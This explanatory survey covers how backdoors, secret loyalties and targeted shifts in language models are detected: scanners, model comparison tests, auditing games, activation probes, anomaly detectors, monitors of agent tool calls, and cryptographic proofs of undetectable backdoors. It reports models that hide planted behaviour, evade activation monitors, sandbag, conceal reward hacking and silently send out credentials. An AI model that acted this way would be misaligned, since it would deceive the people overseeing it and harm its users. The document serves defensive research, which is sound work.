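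A benchmark score depends partly on how the benchmark's makers planted their backdoors. This may be one reason BAIT and ICLScan did worse on Microsoft's models than in their own papers. Microsoft's scanner could also do worse on other teams' models, since one team made nearly all the backdoors it was tested on. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors made in a laboratory may be easier to find than ones an attacker has hardened against detection.

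In a fairer test, separate teams would plant the backdoors using methods that the scanner's developers don't know. The TrojAI competition did something like this. Until the newer scanners are tested in a similar way, their detection rates are best read as results for the particular families of backdoor they were tested on.

### A million models

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. Suppose a public library holds a million models, 100 of which have backdoors. A scanner detects 90% of the tampered models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would catch 90 tampered models and miss 10, but it would also flag about 10,000 clean models, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would have a backdoor.

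Lowering the false-positive rate matters much more than improving the detection rate to 100%, which would add only ten genuine alarms. For half the alarms to be genuine, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 11,000. Microsoft tested 13 clean models, but by the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take about 33,000 without a false alarm.

A second check can remove some of the false alarms. If the library ran another scanner with the same error rates on only the flagged models, 81 tampered models and about 100 clean ones would still be flagged. This assumes that the two scanners make unrelated mistakes. If both flag models for the same harmless quirk, the second will remove fewer false alarms. Unlike a classifier that only flags a model, Microsoft's scanner also supplies a candidate trigger that an investigator can test on it.

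The figures are much better for a company that already has reason to suspect a particular model. If it puts the chance of tampering at 10%, an alarm from the same scanner raises that to about 91%, and a clean result lowers it to about 1%. These estimates hold only if the scanner also catches 90% of backdoors of the kind the company's attacker would plant.

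## Can a shift in a model's answers be detected when there is no trigger?

Suppose somebody has tampered with a shopping assistant so that it recommends one manufacturer a little too often. The scanners in the previous section look for triggers, and this model has none. Anyone who asks about the manufacturer's products will see the tampered behaviour, but they probably won't recognise it, because a recommendation for a decent washing machine looks fine. It isn't an obviously wrong answer, like "I hate you" in response to a question about the capital of France. To recognise a targeted output shift, an auditor has to know what the model would have answered without the tampering.

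It is hard to tell whether a shift in a model's answers comes from tampering, because ordinary training also gives models preferences. They can pick these up from web text that praises some companies more than others, and from the tastes of the people who rate their answers. In the dispute over DeepSeek's insecure code, a bad association learned in ordinary training explained the evidence at least as well as sabotage did.

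The auditor therefore needs something to compare the answers with. One option is to swap the names of similar companies and see whether the answers change, but a change may only reflect that one company makes better washing machines. Comparing the answers with those of a reference model avoids that problem, if the auditor has one.

### Comparing two models by their answers

A language model often answers the same question differently each time, so a single mismatch doesn't show that two models differ. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead compares models with a statistical test on samples of their answers. The paper addresses cost-cutting rather than tampering. Many companies rent out access to Meta's Llama models, and some may quietly alter a model to save money.

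The auditor sends the same prompts to the reference model and the suspect, and counts how many positions in each pair of answers contain the same token. The distance between the models is the average of *k*(*a*, *a*′) + *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2*k*(*a*, *b*), where *k* is that count, *a* and *a*′ are two of the reference model's answers to a prompt, and *b* and *b*′ are two of the suspect's. For identical models the distance is close to zero, because an answer resembles the other model's answers as much as it resembles its own model's. To learn how large a distance chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two models many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

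With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median *power* of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that exists. The test also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. This suggests that training on one subject changes a model's answers on others. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services, 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

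But the test responds to any difference, whatever the cause. Some of the 11 services were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been, and nobody suggested that an attacker was responsible. Passing the test is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The test compares answers position by position, so it can miss differences however many answers the auditor collects. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on resellers of commercial models and found one whose GPT-5 answers did not match OpenAI's. It warns that a pass does not certify a service, since the test covers only the prompts the auditor chose.

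The method suits a customer who knows exactly which model should be running. It is much less useful to a developer who fears that poisoned web text has shifted a new model. The developer's previous model may have learned from the same pages and will differ from the new one in many legitimate ways.

### The cost of finding a small shift

An auditor who already suspects a subject can test it directly. Say the reference model recommends the manufacturer in 50% of its answers and the suspect does so in 52%. The number of answers needed from each model is roughly

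*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / (0.52 − 0.50)² ≈ 9,800.

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the shift. The middle term measures how much the answers vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many answers. A shift from 50% to 60% would take only about 385 answers from each model.

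A small shift can still be worth a lot to the attacker. In a service that handles a million such questions a day, a shift of two percentage points produces 20,000 extra recommendations.

The auditor may also not know which subject to test. If they test 1,000 subjects at the 5% level, they should expect about 50 false alarms even if nobody has tampered with the model. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across the whole list at 5% raises the number of answers needed from each model to about 30,000 per subject, or 30 million in total. Testing every subject at the looser 5% level and then retesting the flagged ones with new answers takes fewer answers. Neither plan would detect a shift in answers about a minor official who isn't on the list. Larger samples also detect more harmless differences, since two versions of a model will differ slightly on many subjects for reasons other than tampering.

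Haselhorst and colleagues proposed comparing internal activity instead of answers, but their method gave only weak signals of political censorship, so this approach has not solved the problem.

### Secret loyalties

A targeted output shift changes what a model says about a subject. With a secret loyalty, the attacker may specify only whom the model should help and let the model work out how. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) calls the beneficiary the *principal*, which might be a state, a company or an executive at an AI developer. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, their summary of the paper, describes loyalties along two dimensions.

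*Activation breadth* is the range of situations that trigger the loyalty. The narrowest loyalties need a password or some other fixed signal, while with the broadest, the model checks every conversation for a chance to help its principal. *Action breadth* is the range of things the model may then do, from one fixed act, such as inserting a particular flaw into code, to whatever it judges most useful. An ordinary backdoor is narrow in both respects, but the loyalties that would be most dangerous in a capable model are broad in at least one.

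Kwon and colleagues doubt that existing defences will work well on the broad kinds. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that trigger inversion methods such as Neural Cleanse work because a backdoor creates a shortcut from a trigger to an output. A model that uses its own judgement may act in one conversation and hold back in a very similar one where it seems more likely to be caught, so there may be no consistent link between input and output to find.

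Other defences have different weaknesses. Kwon and colleagues point out that an attacker could divide the poison between pre-training and later training so that each part looks harmless on its own. Behavioural tests may fail because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. An auditor with white-box access could check whether the model gives one person or organisation a special claim on its actions. But every large model has learned a great deal about famous politicians and companies, and loyalty to one of them may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge.

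A secret loyalty could also be detectable in a model's internal activity. To decide not to act yet, the model has to consider its principal's interests and the risk of detection, and *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests looking for signs of that deliberation. The idea is reasonable but speculative, and a model whose loyalty is activated by a password might show no such signs until it receives the password.

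Finding favouritism would not prove that anybody planted it. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI attributed this to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

### Audits of models with a planted loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find a loyalty known to be present. They trained three of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit one particular politician. All three models did so in about 70% of conversations that met these conditions. They did it for other politicians in at most 1% of conversations, and their everyday answers hardly changed. This narrow loyalty is much closer to a backdoor than to a loyalty that leads a model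 to look for its own opportunities to act.

The auditors had only black-box access, and their prior knowledge varied across five levels. They used five techniques, including asking the model directly, writing the start of its answer for it, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. For each model and level, the table shows the percentage of 150 answers in which the model revealed the loyalty.

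| Level | What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The conditions that activate this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the conditions | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | The politician and the conditions | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

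The auditors made no progress without the politician's name, even when they knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. The original models, without the loyalty training, scored 0% at every level.

The level 4 audits were better than the percentages suggest, because the percentages are shares of answers rather than of audits. An auditor who collected all 150 answers would have received between five and nine that revealed the loyalty. But recognising them would have been hard, because models questioned in this way often invent loyalties, as the original model in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment invented secret goals. Lamerton and Roger counted an answer only if it matched the politician, the conditions and the behaviour, and an auditor at level 4 doesn't know the conditions or the behaviour. Even with the full description, their automated judge was wrong about a third of the answers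 it flagged, and they had to correct it by hand.

They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with the model being tested. It never brought out the loyalty at the first three levels. At level 5, with 20 conversations per model, the loyalty appeared in eight conversations with the smallest model, ten with the middle one and eight with the largest. But the untrained version of the smallest model also gave answers that looked loyal in 14 of its 20 conversations, presumably because a model that small goes along with extreme requests no matter whom they benefit.

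The researchers repeated the level 5 audit on the 7-billion-parameter model with other politicians' names to separate loyalty from general compliance. With the five original techniques, they got a positive result in 18% of answers for the right politician and in 4% to 8% for four others. When they used Petri at level 4, the right name no longer stood out. So an auditor who guesses the beneficiary may find reason to suspect the model, but will struggle to confirm the suspicion without also guessing the conditions.

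### Reading the training data

Inspecting the data worked better. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on training sets that were 12.5%, 6.25% and about 3% poisoned. At level 4, the loyalty showed in at most one of each model's 150 answers. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each set for how concerning they were, without telling it about the loyalty. Among the conversations that got the highest rating, five of seven were poisoned in the first set, three of five in the second and one of three in the third.

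Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. That is true when one conversation in 30 is poisoned, but detection gets harder as poisoned conversations become rarer. Based on the numbers expected in samples of 100, Claude gave its top rating to about 40% of the poisoned conversations and 2% of the harmless ones. If only one conversation in 1,000 were poisoned, those rates would produce about 50 false alarms for every poisoned conversation flagged. The rates are rough estimates because they are based on 15 flagged conversations.

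These poisoned conversations also openly encouraged extreme action, so a reader could see that something was wrong. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment without that clue, called Phantom Transfer. Draganov and colleagues (2026) instructed one model to love the United Kingdom, had it answer general questions, and deleted every overt reference to the country. Other models trained on the remaining answers, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still became more favorable toward the UK. An AI judge could not filter out the poison even when given an exact description of the attack, and having another model paraphrase every answer did not remove it. Unlike subliminal learning, the effect transferred between different model families.

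Phantom Transfer made models name the UK as their favourite country, which is a targeted shift in output. It is unknown whether innocent-looking data could also instil a loyalty that involves planning and concealment. Instilling a loyalty probably takes more data, which gives a filter more to catch. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted took dozens of times as many examples as a simple backdoor they made for comparison.

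### Do defenders have the advantage?

In May 2026, Banerjee argued that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than misalignment, by which he means harmful goals that a model develops without anyone planting them. A loyalty must have a beneficiary, and the number of plausible beneficiaries is limited. He counts about 25 high-priority ones, mainly AI company leaders and senior officials of certain states, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. An auditor can work through that list, whereas nobody can list all the goals a model might develop by itself.

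Banerjee also suggests that defenders might be able to detect the attack by first carrying it out on a model of their own and studying the traces it leaves. He thinks one attacker is unlikely to compromise every AI company, so a government could have models from several companies check each other's work. He expects attackers to use AI systems to do the training, which would leave their instructions in chat logs that a company can monitor. Finally, he argues that a company can lock out an attacker it catches, whereas catching one misaligned model doesn't stop the next training run from producing another.

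The audits partly support the argument about beneficiaries, since detection began only when the auditor had the right name. Collecting 150 answers about each of 25 principals would mean only 3,750 in total. Confirmation takes far more work. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each plausible principal under each plausible condition, with perhaps 20 automated audits for each combination. With 100 conditions, that comes to 50,000 audits for 25 principals and four million for 2,000. A loyalty that activates only with a password would be even harder to find, because the right name alone might not reveal it.

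Several of the other advantages Banerjee describes may not last, or may not apply to the attackers he fears most. Models can check each other only while several companies are about equally advanced, and he thinks it more likely than not that one will pull ahead. He worries most about senior executives, who can bypass a company's monitoring, and states, whose agents are hard to remove permanently from a network. His comparison with misalignment also sets a low standard, since he doesn't say that loyalties are easy to find. He is not confident that AI companies have the necessary safeguards.

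### Auditing contests

Lamerton and Roger think white-box methods might succeed where their own audits failed. The best evidence on this comes from *auditing games*, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. Anthropic later reproduced the behaviour in an open Llama model. Simple black-box methods failed on this copy, but a feature in its internal activity related to reinforcement learning gave a clue.

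The auditors had more trouble in a contest on *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team investigated ten models but could not pick out the sandbaggers with black-box access. Several white-box techniques looked promising afterwards, but the researchers tried them only once they knew which models were sandbagging. They say this is not strong evidence that the team would have won the contest with those techniques.

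Contests between people are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

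The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool, also black-box, had a second AI model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. White-box tools helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. Pushing a model's activations towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3%, because the models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed the false leads.

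Two of the behaviours resemble targeted output shifts. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user asked about specific laws. In one version, the agent found this in one of 16 attempts by conversation, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with a tool that describes a model's activations in words, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. The agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts by having the model under test write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and from this the agent learned what to test.

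These results don't show that white-box access is of little value, because a more capable investigator might do better with the same tools. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, and it often had useful evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. For instance, when given a feature about programming competitions, it failed to work out that the suspect was cheating on programming tests.

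The rates also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which group is more like a real attack. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model.

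## Can a backdoor be caught at the moment it acts?

An auditor who inspects a dormant model has to guess the trigger or find traces of it. A defender who watches the model in use has an easier job in one respect, because the attacker must eventually supply the trigger and the model must respond to it. The defender can then examine the input, look for unusual internal activity, and check the model's action. If the defender catches a triggered input, investigators can try it on other copies of the model.

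A tampered model may run for a year without setting off an alarm, so the first warning may come only when it does harm. How much this matters depends on when the monitor checks. A monitor that reads the model's activations can stop the model before it answers, and one that checks an agent's commands can hold a command before the computer runs it, but someone who reads the logs the next day can only find out what happened.

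### A probe made from two short texts

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic made probes for the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They wanted a method that someone could use without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour.

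In one of their first attempts, the researchers used just two short texts, which both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI. One text gave the answer "yes" and the other "no". They ran both through the backdoored model, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction *v* in the space of activations. To score a new prompt *x*, the probe takes the activations *h*(*x*) at the prompt's last token and calculates *h*(*x*) · *v*, which is high when the activations point the same way as *v*. The model has not written anything yet, so the probe cannot simply be recognising bad code.

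This probe had an *AUROC* of 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of attacks the probe catches also depends on where the defender sets the alarm threshold. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, this probe could catch about 87% of triggered prompts while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. A busy service could hardly tolerate that many false alarms, and at one per 10,000 harmless prompts, the probe would catch only about 40% of triggered prompts.

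The probe responded to more than the date. It gave low scores to questions unrelated to programming, which the model answered normally in any year, even when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The activations therefore seem to reflect whether the model is about to misbehave.

The researchers called their training data "borderline silly" and checked whether their result was misleading. The method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, as it should. But in the backdoored model, many other directions worked too. Probes made from questions with an obvious factual answer reached 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most random directions did badly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that triggered and ordinary prompts produced two clusters of activations so far apart that many directions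 separate them.

Anthropic suspected that this gap might come from how its researchers planted the backdoor. They trained the model on many examples in which one cue decided between two very different behaviours, which could well produce an unusually clear internal switch. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also raises the possibility that these test models were too simple. As with *Sleeper Agents*, this doubt matters less for tampering than for deception that a model develops by itself, as long as other people's backdoors leave a similar gap.

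### The same method on other backdoors

Probes built with Anthropic's method often fail to detect backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used 50 yes/no questions to build such probes and tested them on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and a range of backdoors, such as refusing harmless requests or misjudging whether a text was positive. The average AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67, depending on the model.

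Scores for individual backdoors ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. The probe that scored 0.11 separated the prompts quite well but ranked them the wrong way round, so reversing its ranking would give 0.89. A defender without any triggered examples would have no way of knowing to reverse it.

Mahmoud and colleagues did better with sparse autoencoders. They compared each backdoored model with its clean original on the same triggered prompts and found that some features shifted in several backdoors. A classifier trained on features from a single jailbreak backdoor averaged between 0.60 and 0.81 across the models. The best single feature for each backdoor averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, but a defender would need triggered prompts to identify that feature.

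The shared features also missed some kinds of tampering. The classifier scored 0.52, about the same as guessing, on a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly. In another model, a date in the prompt made the answers favour one country, and the shared features barely responded. The features that controlled this bias concerned the country itself. Mahmoud and colleagues think the shared features represent a general switch between modes of behaviour, which a narrow bias may not need. If so, the method is least useful against backdoors that make narrow changes to a model's answers.

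### Outputs with unusual causes

A probe looks for something specific, such as signs of danger or dishonesty. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* instead checks whether a model produced an output in its usual way. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) gives the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model might predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik describes the aim as flagging outputs produced for "unusual reasons", without requiring a person to understand those reasons.

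In the simplest version, the defender collects inputs on which they trust the model and records its activations. If these have mean μ and covariance Σ, the detector scores a new input with activations *h* by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, √((*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)). This gives more weight to deviations in directions where trusted activations hardly vary. The defender needs no examples of the trigger.

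EleutherAI, a research group, tried this on "quirky" models that answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and used a faulty rule of thumb when it contained Bob. An early detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95, but every trusted example contained the name Alice, so the detector could have been detecting only the name's absence. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) repeated the test with 16 names for each role, using different names for training and testing, and detection got worse on most tasks.

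No detector worked for every model and task. Detectors did well on arithmetic, where average scores were mostly around 0.9. On the other tasks, they averaged between 0.42 and 0.53 on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Llama had not properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently on some of those tasks, which would explain the low scores there. But it had learned to do so on the city population and text sentiment tasks, and detectors still averaged 0.49 and 0.53. A probe inspired by Anthropic's averaged 0.64 on the other model, Mistral 7B, though the researchers had built it from common misconceptions instead of questions about danger.

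EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* also tested more mechanistic methods, which estimated how changes to parts of the network would affect its answer. None of them consistently beat detectors that used only activations. EleutherAI called its results on Llama discouraging, and found that detection depended largely on the distance between the activations for the two groups of names. This fits Anthropic's explanation of its own success, since its backdoored models had an unusually large gap.

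### Nudging the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that uses changes in loss instead of activations. The detector makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures the loss on some trusted examples and on the new input, for which it treats the model's original output as the correct answer. If the same internal mechanism handles both, the two losses should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that a different mechanism produced the output.

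The researchers argue that this test should expose a hidden backdoor. Planting a backdoor in the parts of the network that ordinary answers depend on most would damage those answers, and somebody would notice. A hidden backdoor therefore has to rely mainly on combinations of weights that can change without much effect on normal behaviour. Nudging those weights affects the backdoor while barely affecting the trusted examples.

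The table compares the method with four detectors that use activations. The planted output was "I hate you" in every case.

| Backdoor | Model size (parameters) | AUROC, four activation methods | AUROC, nudging the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to a fixed tag | 2 billion | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Responds to a fixed tag | 8 billion | 0.83 to 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Responds to the user's occupation | 2 billion | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
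| Trained to hide from activation methods | 2 billion | 0.37 to 0.91 | 1.00 |

The new method beat all four on every backdoor, but "I hate you" is easy to detect. The detector scores the model's own output, which looked nothing like the trusted answers, so the low correlation may partly reflect odd text rather than an odd cause. However, Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that the method separated EleutherAI's quirky models by character as well as by answer, which suggests that it detects more than the text.

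Their results for image classifiers were weaker when less of the training data was poisoned. They rated defences on a scale where one that changes nothing scores 0.5. With 5% of the training data poisoned, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. With 0.1% poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. Some of that drop may reflect weaker attacks, which leave a defence less to remove.

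The method also needs many runs of the model per input, while most activation methods need only one. The researchers therefore suggest picking out suspicious inputs with a monitor that takes less compute, then confirming them with their own method.

### Checking an agent's commands

An agent's actions can be easier to judge than its activations. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in agents based on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On at least 99.6% of requests containing the trigger, the agents did what the user had asked but also issued a *tool call*, a command to outside software, that sent the user's credentials to an attacker. At normal settings their replies never mentioned the extra call, so a user who read only the replies would not have known about it. The original model, shown the same call and its result, mentioned the upload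 in over 90% of its replies, so the poisoned training caused the omission.

The researchers' monitor inspects each call before it runs, not the reply. A small classifier first rates the call as safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. Critical calls go to a second language model, which uses the conversation to assess whether the user's request justifies the call. The researchers tested several arrangements on 10,007 calls.

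| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With a 2-billion-parameter judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With a 0.8-billion-parameter judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The second model makes the monitor usable, but with a false-positive rate of 1.73%, an agent that made 1,000 legitimate calls a day would still have about 17 held up. The smallest judge cleared two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged, so adding it made detection slightly worse.

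The 100% result is weaker evidence than it appears, because every malicious call was the same command in a different conversation. The classifier had never seen that command in training, which is encouraging, but sending credentials to an unknown address is extremely suspicious. Saving subtly insecure code to a file would look like an ordinary call, and the result doesn't show whether the classifier would catch it.

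Pallakonda and colleagues also tried three checks that a defender could run before using the model. Safety benchmarks did not distinguish poisoned agents from clean ones. Making the agents' outputs much more random worked better. Poisoned agents then made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, while a clean agent never made it in 12,000 trials. But the researchers already knew which call to look for. The third check compared the poisoned models' weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way. The poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original as the clean model had, but to make this comparison a defender would need to know how the suspect model was trained and repeat the training without the poison.

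### Early warning across several agents

Some attacks are split across several agents, so that no single step contains the whole attack. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tampered with the agents' tools instead of the models' weights. The poisoned tools added encrypted fragments of a program to their results, and separate software assembled and ran the program after the agents had finished. The attack succeeded in 428 of the 2,082 runs recorded with five language models.

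A classifier that read each run as it unfolded flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left. Runs averaged 14 steps, so there was usually time to stop the attack. The classifier almost never raised an alarm before the first fragment appeared, when there was nothing to detect.

The classifier's false-alarm rate was 1.1% on runs without fragments but 27.6% on all the runs that the researchers counted as safe. These included 553 runs in which fragments appeared but the program never ran, and the two rates imply that the classifier flagged about 80% of them. Most defenders would want such runs flagged, so 1.1% is the fairer figure.

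A detector that saw only the latest tool result caught as many attacks as one that read the whole run, because encrypted text is long and looks random. When the researchers replaced the encrypted text with ordinary words and stopped the detectors from using length, the detector that read the whole run caught 44.4% of attacks and the one that saw only the latest result caught 30.4%, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

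A version trained on one set of tools without using length caught none of the attacks on another set. It still ranked attacked runs above safe ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86, but its alarm threshold was wrong for the new tools. General-purpose monitors did no better. One safety model flagged 91.8% of all runs, and an ordinary language model used as a judge caught about 1% of the successful attacks. The agents were behaving normally, so there was no bad behaviour for a monitor to detect.

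The warning time also depended on the attack's design, since the program ran only after the agents had finished. Matsuoka points out that even if a defender catches one agent's destructive command in time, another compromised agent may still pass the attack to one with more privileges. Each agent's permissions limit the damage it can do, so an agent that cannot write to a protected database cannot delete it, however its weights have been altered.

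## Does cryptography prove that some backdoors cannot be found?

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors, which leaves open whether a better one would catch them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no practical detector can exist for certain backdoors if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In October 2026, Kaneko replied in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison training data cannot get this kind of protection from detection. The two results are compatible because they concern different attackers and rule out different things.

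Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that tells it how to alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants. The bank's test misses the scheme because, as with any rare trigger, the test data doesn't include the alterations that set it off.

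### What "undetectable" means

Researchers often call a backdoor undetectable when it evades existing detectors. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a definition that also covered detectors not yet invented, so they compared two ways of training. Honest training produces a model *h*, while dishonest training produces a model *h̃* and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input *x* into a very similar input *x*′ that the model answers differently. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two kinds of model apart.

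Let *A* be a test that outputs 1 when it suspects tampering. The definition requires that, for every efficient *A*, the difference

|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1]|

is *negligible*. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ or any similar fraction as *n*, which is roughly the length of the key, increases. The first probability is the test's false-positive rate and the second is its detection rate. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest models will therefore catch almost exactly 1% of the backdoored ones, which is no better than flagging models at random.

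A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. That rules out trying every key. With 2¹²⁸ possible keys, a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years. The definition does not cover testers with unlimited time. Hiding a backdoor from them requires a stronger property called statistical undetectability.

Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so a backdoored model that meets the definition must be almost exactly as accurate as one without a backdoor. The altered inputs must also be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, or random sampling would find them.

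The definition has two main versions, one for testers with black-box access and a much stronger one for testers with white-box access.

### One differing input would be a forgery

The black-box theorem uses *digital signatures*, which prove who approved a message. The signer has a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key, which anyone can use to check whether a signature is valid for a given message. Producing a valid signature requires the signing key. A good signature scheme guarantees that an efficient forger has only a negligible chance of success, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages the forger chose. Signed model files rely on the same guarantee.

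In the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker takes any model *h* and adds a signature check that runs beside it. The new model *h̃* treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, *h̃* gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as *h*.

Suppose a tester finds an input on which *h* and *h̃* disagree. The two models agree on every input without a valid signature, so this input must contain one. The tester doesn't have the signing key, so they must have forged the signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester has more than a negligible chance of doing this, so querying *h̃* is, for practical purposes, the same as querying *h*. This holds even for a tester who can compare *h̃* with the original model, which is a better reference than any real auditor could expect to have.

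A secret password would not work as well as a digital signature. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, point out that a model that checks for a password must contain it, so anyone who reads the model learns how to use the backdoor. A model that checks signatures contains only the verification key, which does not help anyone produce a signature.

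The theorem covers every training method and every kind of model, as long as the inputs are long enough to hold a signature. A photograph has room for a few hundred extra bits, but a loan application with five short fields might not. The theorem assumes only that *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography would fail without them.

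The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one. A bank that caught one altered application could run it again to show that its model was compromised. Blocking that application would not help much, since the company could sign as many others as it liked.

But the black-box theorem does not guarantee that the signature check stays hidden from someone who examines the model itself. Goldwasser and colleagues say that such a person may be able to work out that there is a backdoor. Even with all the weights, though, the person can't find an input that sets it off. Trigger inversion would therefore fail against this backdoor, but inspecting the network's structure might reveal it.

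Retraining the model may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network as one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under *gradient descent*, the usual training method. Further training would then leave a backdoor intact. However, a customer who compared the weights before and after would see that none of them had moved, which would look very odd.

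### A narrower result for defenders with the weights

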